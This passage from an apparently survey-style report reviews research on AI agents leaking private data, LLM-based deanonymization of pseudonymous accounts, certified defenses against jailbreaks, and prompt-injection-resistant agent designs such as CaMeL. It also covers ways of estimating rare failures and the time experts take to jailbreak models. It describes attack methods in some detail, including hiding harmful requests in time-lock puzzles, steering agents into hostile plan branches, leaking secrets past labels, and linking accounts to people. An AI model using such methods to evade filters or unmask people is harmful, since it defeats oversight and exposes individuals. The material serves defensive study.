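| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

These leak rates do not represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something and worded the instructions to encourage too much detail. For example, the instructions asked for a complete account in the source's own words, though they never asked for the private facts. No third party planted instructions in the files, so prompt injection would be a further cause of leaks.

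All six agents completed at least 95% of the tasks, but the one that leaked most did so almost three times as often as the one that leaked least. An agent can therefore be useful and still leak less than most of these did. The same Claude model leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one framework and 43.6% in another, so the framework matters too.

Repeated runs revealed more leaks, and 46.0% of that agent's tasks leaked at least once in five runs. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of leaking in each run, the figure would be 86%. The agent's leaks are therefore concentrated in certain kinds of task, which a developer could look for.

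The agents were better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers they should have withheld, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They may respond to the type of information without giving enough weight to who receives it.

An earlier test of agents in company settings, *CI-Work* (2026), found privacy violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), developers can also accidentally cause a model to violate privacy norms by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

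### Who decides what counts as a leak?

All these numbers depend on somebody's view of what is appropriate. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three people: one who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who rarely worries about privacy. A fact counted as private only if all three objected to sharing it. This should leave mostly clear cases, but any blind spots in the model would affect all three characters.

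A human annotator checked a sample and agreed with the label for 94.3% of the 157 facts marked private. The annotator disagreed, for example, about personal preferences that an agent shared with hotel staff, and thought sharing them might improve the service. Agents leaked preferences more than any other type of information, so part of that high rate may reflect disagreement about whether sharing them violates privacy.

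Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked people instead. They collected 3,516 judgements from 599 paid annotators, who read pairs of replies by agents and marked whether each leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed. Two annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time. Since two people who answered at random would often agree too, researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

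κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For leaks, chance agreement was about 51%, so κ was 0.56, which is moderate. For omissions, annotators agreed 75.8% of the time, but they marked omissions so rarely that chance would give about 72%, so κ was only 0.12. Four judge models, compared in pairs, had an average κ of 0.47 for leaks. This rose to 0.71 when the models were given people's judgements of other replies to the same request.

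Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness, and some reflects different values, which more labelling will not remove. Researchers can instead take norms from the law. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes benchmarks based on the US health privacy law HIPAA or on court rulings. These norms have authority, but the law barely covers most secrets between friends, and people may object to a disclosure that is legal.

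An assistant could settle most questions about Maria's diagnosis by asking the user, but this would not work for the job applicant, because the user there is the recruiter and the applicant takes no part in the conversation. Benchmarks could at least report separate leak rates for facts on which people agree and facts they dispute. A high leak rate for the first kind would be a clear fault in the agent.

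### Identifying people from public fragments

A language model can also harm the privacy of people who have never used one. Du and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from people's online comments about as well as human analysts. Mireshghallah and Li show a research agent finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-reset questions.

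The largest study of full identification is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026). It tested whether language models could link a pseudonymous account to its owner, or to another account of the same person. For most of the study, the researchers avoided unmasking anonymous users by taking people who had publicly linked their accounts and removing the links, or by splitting one person's posts into two artificial accounts.

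Lermen and colleagues compared their system with an older method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used on anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had published for a contest called the Netflix Prize. Narayanan and Shmatikov identified some of the raters by matching their ratings to public profiles on a film website. Their method needs structured data, such as ratings, so Lermen and colleagues adapted it to each of their own datasets.

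The main measures are recall (the share of people with a match whom the system identifies correctly) and precision (the share of its guesses that are right). The table gives recall at 99% precision.

| Accounts to match | People to identify | Candidate accounts | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
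| Posts in different film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Near 0% | About 33% |

Recall was as high as 68% at 90% precision. People who wrote more were easier to find. In the film forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

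In a separate test, agents with web access tried to name the owners of 338 Hacker News accounts. They named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per account. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent on 33 of 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They believe the agent identified nine of the scientists, but they had to check the matches by hand and cannot be certain.

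These results may overstate the danger to careful people. Somebody who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile is probably not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Every person in the table also had a match among the candidates. In reality many would not, which lowers precision. If π is the share of people with a match, then

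precision = π × T / (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Among people who have a match, T is the share the system identifies correctly and W is the share it links to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match whom it links to an account anyway. Suppose T is 50% and both W and F are 1%. If everybody has a match, precision, the share of the system's identifications that are correct, is 98%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%.

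An attacker can respond by withholding guesses unless the system is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their system would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is weaker than it looks, because reaching that precision would mean wrongly matching only about one in a million people who have no match. A test with 5,000 unmatched people is too small to measure that rate.

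The models may have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training, but memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, because letting a model reason for longer raised recall on the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1%. The accounts are also public, so a model could read them even if it had memorized none of them.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to their users' posts. They doubt that AI providers can block the attack, because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results, looks like ordinary work. The same difficulty arises when an attacker splits a forbidden question into innocent parts. Providers may still catch some attackers who process thousands of profiles through one account, but a person looking for one former partner would be much harder to notice.

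Each fact used in such an attack may be public, and a skilled investigator could have combined them before, but doing so is now easier. The Dagstuhl working group argues that connecting public facts can itself be a harm, and contextual integrity helps explain why. For example, someone who mentions their divorce on an anonymous forum is writing for strangers, but once the post is matched to their name, it can reach their colleagues.

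### Has research neglected these harms?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers have concentrated on memorisation, although the most pressing harms come from other sources. As evidence, they counted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, using a language model to sort them by the kind of harm they address.

| Kind of harm | Share of papers |
|---|---|
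| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of conversations through the provider | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Leakage from context and agents | 2.0% |
| Gathering of scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The last two rows represent about 26 and three papers. Mireshghallah and Li checked the sorting on 50 papers and found it was right for 96%. A 4% error rate across the whole collection would misplace about 53 papers, more than the last two rows combined, so the exact sizes of those rows are unreliable. Such errors would be too few to explain the broad imbalance.

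The period matters more because few people used chatbots or agents before late 2022, so a ten-year total is a poor measure of what researchers study now. Sharma and colleagues compare their work with eight earlier benchmarks for leaks from assistants and agents, all from 2024 or later. The selection also leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where Mireshghallah and Li themselves find relevant work.

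The second row is mostly work on encryption and on training without collecting data in one place. Mireshghallah and Li note that such methods do little about confusing consent forms or court orders, so 43.6% overstates the attention given to the harms that users actually face from providers.

The count of papers shows that these conferences had published little on agents and public fragments by 2025, but it cannot show which harms are the most pressing. That would require measuring how many people each kind of harm affects and how badly, and Mireshghallah and Li list incidents instead. Researchers may also write more about training data because its precise definitions let them make progress. Mireshghallah and Li call memorisation, the word-for-word copying of pretraining data, "overrated", but the count does not show this, and Ahmed and colleagues have since reported extracting almost entire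 books from a commercial model.

### Language models as privacy tools

The Dagstuhl working group points out that language models may defend privacy better than older tools because they can interpret text in context. A model could warn users before they reveal too much, stop an agent from sending a private file, or rewrite a document so that nobody can tell whom it describes. The group adds that researchers still need to define privacy for such uses, find ways to measure the risk, and make sure attackers cannot bypass the safeguards.

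The simplest defence is to tell an agent to be careful. Tamber and colleagues tried this on 200 scenarios that they chose because models had leaked information in them. The table shows the percentage of replies that leaked something and the percentage that left out something the task needed.

| Model | Leaks, ordinary prompt | Leaks, privacy prompt | Omissions, ordinary prompt | Omissions, privacy prompt |
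|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 | 22.8 | 10.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 30.3 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| Nemotron 4B | 56.1 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| Nemotron 4B, trained on people's judgements | 28.6 | 17.8 | 51.2 | 55.5 |

The privacy prompt reduced leaks by about a third in the large models but hardly helped the small one. Training the small model with a reward based on the annotators' judgements halved its leaks under the ordinary prompt without making it omit more necessary information, though it still did so in about half of its replies. Another training method would have scored better on a test that measured only leaks, since it reduced them slightly further, to 27.8%, but it raised omissions to 62.4%.

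A model can also remove private details before they leave the user's computer. Mireshghallah and Li describe Rescriber, a browser extension that uses a model with 8 billion parameters to mark personal information in a message, then lets the user decide what to send. The model did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o. Removing details protects them from a breach at the provider or a court order, but it only works for details the user can leave out. Maria, for example, cannot remove her diagnosis from a question about her medication.

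Anonymising a whole text is harder. In the study by Lermen and colleagues, a language model removed names, links and account handles from the profiles of the 338 Hacker News users, but agents still identified two thirds of the users. The researchers deliberately kept details such as employers and interests, so they did not test the best possible anonymiser, but the result does show that removing direct identifiers is not enough. The study also cites research in which language models anonymised text while keeping it useful, and other research in which even sophisticated methods left clues. In a study of anonymised court decisions, by contrast, the best models struggled to identify the people involved.

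An anonymiser therefore needs the same kind of test as a jailbreak defence, with an adaptive attacker and a measure of how useful the anonymised text remains. Even a good result holds only for a limited time, because anyone can keep a copy of a published text and try again with a stronger model.

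## Can security be proved, for the model or for the system around it?

Unlike testing, a proof can show that a defence will withstand every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers have such proofs for image classifiers and have tried to extend them to language models. Others accept that an attacker may manipulate the model and try to prove that the software around it limits the damage.

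### A certificate for an image

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer for a particular input stays the same however an attacker changes that input within a stated limit. For large networks, the main method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest guarantee it can give. It has four steps:

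1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the counts, estimate a lower limit p_A on the probability of that answer and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other.
4. Compute the radius R within which the most common answer cannot change.

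R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The radius limits the length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by the full brightness range or 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each.

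The method works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, which puts a calculable limit on how much the counts can change. The calculation assumes the worst classifier consistent with the counts, so it requires no knowledge of the network's internals and applies to networks of any size. Because the counts come from sampling, the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

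On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. These radii are small compared with the changes allowed under the 4/255 limit from the first section. An attacker may then change all of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture, and the length of the change can reach about 6.

### Erasing tokens

Software can delete words from a prompt, although it can't add a little noise to a word. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses deletion to protect a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request to fool the filter. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, then with its last two erased, and so on up to 20.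 If the filter flags any version, the defence rejects the prompt.

One of those versions must be the original request without the gibberish. If the filter flags that request on its own, the attack fails, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The amount of computation required depends on where the attacker may add tokens.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check for an input of 100 tokens |
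|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

The middle row comes from counting blocks. A block of j tokens can start in 101 − j places, so there are 1,810 blocks of up to 20 tokens, plus the unaltered input. Kumar and colleagues could test only small numbers of scattered tokens. Checking a harmless prompt for six of them took 28 seconds on average.

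The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92% on 520 requests. With a small classifier trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples. The certificate does not cover plain requests that the filter misses, or attackers who reword a request, spread it over several messages or add more than 20 tokens.

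More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811. Real errors are less independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained their classifier on harmless prompts with pieces missing, and it still accepted about 98% of harmless prompts when checking for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens.

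Other researchers have adapted smoothing itself. SmoothLLM, an early example, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies. Its original proof assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack usually fails. Such certificates can also take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and its full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

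### Meaning, topics and samples of prompts

Ideally, a certificate would cover every prompt with the same meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) comes closest, with a guarantee against replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary-like database. It doesn't cover most ways of rephrasing a request, such as turning it into a story. Despite its name, the guarantee of "Certified Semantic Smoothing", from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), is also limited. It assumes that the attacker changes only a limited number of tokens and that the tokens giving the prompt its structure stay fixed.

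*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by certifying outputs. It sets an upper limit on the probability that a model produces off-topic text, whatever the prompt. In its example, a company whose model gives about a billion replies a year, and which can tolerate one off-topic reply in that time, needs a limit of about one in a billion. The method suits an assistant with one narrow job, such as answering tax questions, though it does not stop the assistant from giving bad tax advice. It is less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, which has hardly any topics that are off limits in every context.

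Many recent guarantees cover an average over a source of prompts instead of every prompt near a given one. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits on how likely a model is to break a rule on each prompt, and uses 300 randomly drawn prompts to estimate what share are risky. Its results mostly certify that the models are insecure. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models. In its toxicity test, the lower limit was between 83% and 90% for three models, but 14% and 26% for the other two. *Lumos* (2025) extends the idea to three-turn conversations, in which software picks each question either at random from those related to the previous question or based on the model's previous reply.

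The source of examples may consist of attacks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the error rate of judge models on new examples, and one of its test sets contains only jailbreak attempts. Like Conf-Guard's guarantee, this one no longer holds if the source changes. Guarantees about harm also depend on who or what identifies it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of an output that a given "safety oracle" classifies as harmful. If that oracle is a judge model, its errors can make the bound wrong about actual harm even when the mathematics is correct.

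### What the impossibility proofs assume

In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) study models that follow if-then rules written in the prompt, such as "If I have Sheep, then I can create Wool," a recipe from the game Minecraft. They construct a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that applies such rules correctly. They then prove that an attacker can make this transformer lose a fact, skip a rule or reach a false conclusion by adding to its input. The network sums the contributions of all the rules that apply, so an added entry with a large negative value can cancel one of them.

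The proof applies to this constructed network, and its attacker adds numbers that may not correspond to any real token, so Xue and colleagues also ran experiments. In small networks that had learned the rules from data, the attacks on facts and rules worked almost every time, but the theoretical attack for forcing a conclusion failed. Against versions of GPT-2 trained on the recipes, an automated attack using real tokens made the model ignore a chosen rule in 11% to 29% of cases. In Llama 3, a handwritten jailbreak reduced the model's attention to a rule, as the theory predicts, but this test had only 15 examples. Xue and colleagues call the connection to large models "only correlational". The rules were all in the prompt, so the results do not cover refusals that a model learned in training.

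*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but the filter finishes too soon to solve it.

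The theorem shows that a model exists for which no fast prompt filter works. Ball and colleagues build that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In a stronger version of the theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key, much as with a backdoored model, and even a slower filter fails.

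The main theorem also does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would have to make the filter itself safe. But a company may reasonably pay for a second model that only checks the first, since checking is a narrower job than answering every request. Their theorem about filters on the model's output applies only when harm is hard to recognise; otherwise, they say, such a filter is trivial to build. Their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety is therefore too broad, because they have ruled out only a filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model.

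### A plan that outside text cannot change

A language model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart, but developers can separate them in the software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In one design, a separate model without tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file could still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it could not make the agent send other files to a stranger. Under all six designs, the agent can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks.

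The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, and colleagues. It builds on a design with two models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
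2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, rules written in ordinary code check the labels.

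If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still change the email's contents. The labels help when outside data affect something more important, such as a payment. If the account number comes from an emailed bill, a rule can block the payment or require the user to confirm it.

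According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded.

### Leaks, lost tasks and steering

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's labels. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. If the program changes a variable only for customers with small balances, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is large but carries no label. The other leak occurs because CaMeL does not track secrets through the loop that retries failed programs. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated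 attempts can reveal the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Garby and colleagues then built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that secrets cannot influence public outputs. The proof assumes that the developer labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. Randori's plan can also mark certain outside data as trusted in advance, which weakens the protection against injected data but not the protection of secrets. They compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each.

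| Agent | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without label checks | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with label checks | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

The checks blocked every attack but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The completion rate is far below the 77% reported for CaMeL, although that figure covers other kinds of task and a different model. The margins of error for CaMeL are also more than 20 percentage points because there were only 16 tasks.

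Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded even without the checks, because in about two thirds of the test cases the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call. The checks therefore added little security to offset their drawbacks in this test, but AgentDojo's attacks are static. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the data that a plan does use, which the checks protect. In both of Randori's failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot stop this attack without also blocking the task, because the user told the agent to obey the file.

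Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can also steer the agent into the wrong branch. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, the agent may click on an advertisement that looks like one and end up on the attacker's website, even though it followed its plan exactly. Label rules are little help because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

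Other gaps follow from what these systems are designed to protect. CaMeL does not try to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for trusting the user's first prompt, which may include hostile text the user pasted in. Asking users to approve risky steps helps only while they read the requests carefully. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) accepts that a model or a person will still have to make some decisions, and argues that such designs are valuable because they make those decisions narrow and well defined.

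*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also reports a small adaptive test of Progent, the defence that restricts tool calls. Progent cut the success rate of a static attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, the agent used a weak model, and the tailored wording may have made the attack less persuasive to that model. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

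### A check with a list of secrets

Some checks outside the model are much simpler. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions and tested nine configurations, one of them with no defence. A language model attacked for up to 500 rounds, sending ten messages per round and improving the most successful ones.

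Five defences failed almost completely after 39 to 277 rounds. Four of them relied on the model to obey security instructions, and the fifth screened the user's messages. The two configurations that never leaked both included a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on these two, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

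They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results is less clear. When they combined all the defences except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none scored above 0.1. Leaking a single secret scored 0.3, so these leaks were fragments such as the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions.

The task suited the output check unusually well because the developer knew the secrets in advance, and each was a fixed string that a normal reply would not need to contain. Software can search for such strings reliably, and no prompt can persuade it to stop. There is no comparable list of all harmful advice, or of everything that might embarrass a user in front of an employer.

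The scoring also favoured the check. Both the check and the scoring program searched for exact matches, so a reply that disguised or described a secret could get past the check and still count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss such leaks. The paper recommends security testing, and they work partly for a company that sells it.

Following their advice to keep secrets out of prompts protects the secrets better than the check does. If a separate service holds the password and logs in for the model, the model never receives the password and so cannot reveal it in any wording. An attacker might still trick the model into misusing the service, so the service needs its own limits on what it will do.

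## How can the remaining risk be put into numbers?

Where no proof is available, a developer has to estimate how often a system fails, how much effort an attack takes and how much harm it does. Even a clean test result leaves a lot of room for failure. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent prompts from the same source and gets no harmful reply. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the probability of this result is

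(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails on 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is about 5%. A tester who sees none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Even a rate of 0.1% per attempt means a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts, by the same formula as for repeated sampling in extraction.

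Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but adaptive attackers base each prompt on earlier replies and can reuse prompts that work. The filter PIGuard, for example, stopped all the static attacks on Gemini but only a minority of the adaptive ones, so an upper limit calculated from the static result would have been far too low.

The developer also has to decide what to measure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a task fails, the rate of a particular event per reply or per hour, and the expected severity. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a person who sends 20 messages a day has about a 50% chance of seeing a harmful reply within a year. A service that answers 10 million messages a day produces 1,000 harmful replies daily, but neither number measures how bad those replies are.

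### Measuring rare failures

For accidental failures, the tester mainly needs a realistic sample of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, which starts from real conversations with a recent model. The developer removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off before a reply and has the new model write that reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will fail, and the developer can check it against real use after release.

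Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method loses precision when failures are so rare that the sample contains few or none. Deliberate attacks find more failures but do not show how often those failures would occur in use.

Importance sampling can combine the two. The tester oversamples inputs that are likely to cause failures, then gives each failure on an input x the weight

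P(x) / Q(x)

where P(x) is the input's probability in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of requests are of a difficult kind, and the model fails on 5% of those and on no others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary tests would find half a failure on average. A thousand tests of the difficult kind would find about 50, and a weight of 1/100 for each gives the right rate.

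*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trial runs to decide where to sample. For models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the replies to a single query. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, and can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Outsiders cannot use this method on a closed model, because making the unsafe version requires changing the model's internal activity. Importance sampling can also miss failures in regions the tester rarely samples.

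Eshra and colleagues need only the model's replies to estimate how likely a prompt is to cause extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes the provider's computing power. They first find the length that the longest 10% of replies exceed, then search among similar prompts for the longest 10% of those, and so on. If, after two such rounds, 20 of the next 100 replies pass the final limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. However, the estimates varied a lot with the random procedure used to pick the words in each prompt. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer them as a common measure for comparing models, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

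### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer may also want to know about failures too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

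ψ = −log(−log p)

The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest score among n queries grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) ≈ c + d × log n

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger number of queries. An invented example shows the effect.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
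|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each of the 1,000 test queries is unlikely to elicit a harmful reply if sent once. But 100,000 queries are forecast to include one that elicits a harmful reply about once in 60 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts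 that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test with whole replies, the method predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. It also worked on ordinary instructions such as "act as a health assistant", with an average error of 5 percentage points. The harmful behaviour in that test was choosing a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question.

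A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked. Above all, the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The forecast doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak, however many queries the developer tested. The method may therefore be most useful after release, when the developer can keep refitting the line to new queries and treat a rise as a warning.

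### Counting the attacker's hours

An attacker who learns has no fixed success rate, but a tester can measure how much time, how much money or how many queries the attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long its experts take to jailbreak each model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gives a 40-fold difference in this time between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's attack team, puts the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The team had still jailbroken every system it tested.

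Several figures from 2026 concern hacking. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports the institute's times for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SC Media describes a public bug bounty in which Anthropic invited people to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Fable 5.1, which the contractor Trajectory Labs attacked. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a whole class of requests.

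| Model | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | UK AISI | Hours for single messages, days for agents | A jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | Bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for particular tasks, none universal |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete attack using this model alone |

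The table does not rank the models, because the tests differed. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had to work on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, so the developer chose the test. Trajectory Labs instead had to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The kind of request can also matter more than the model. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

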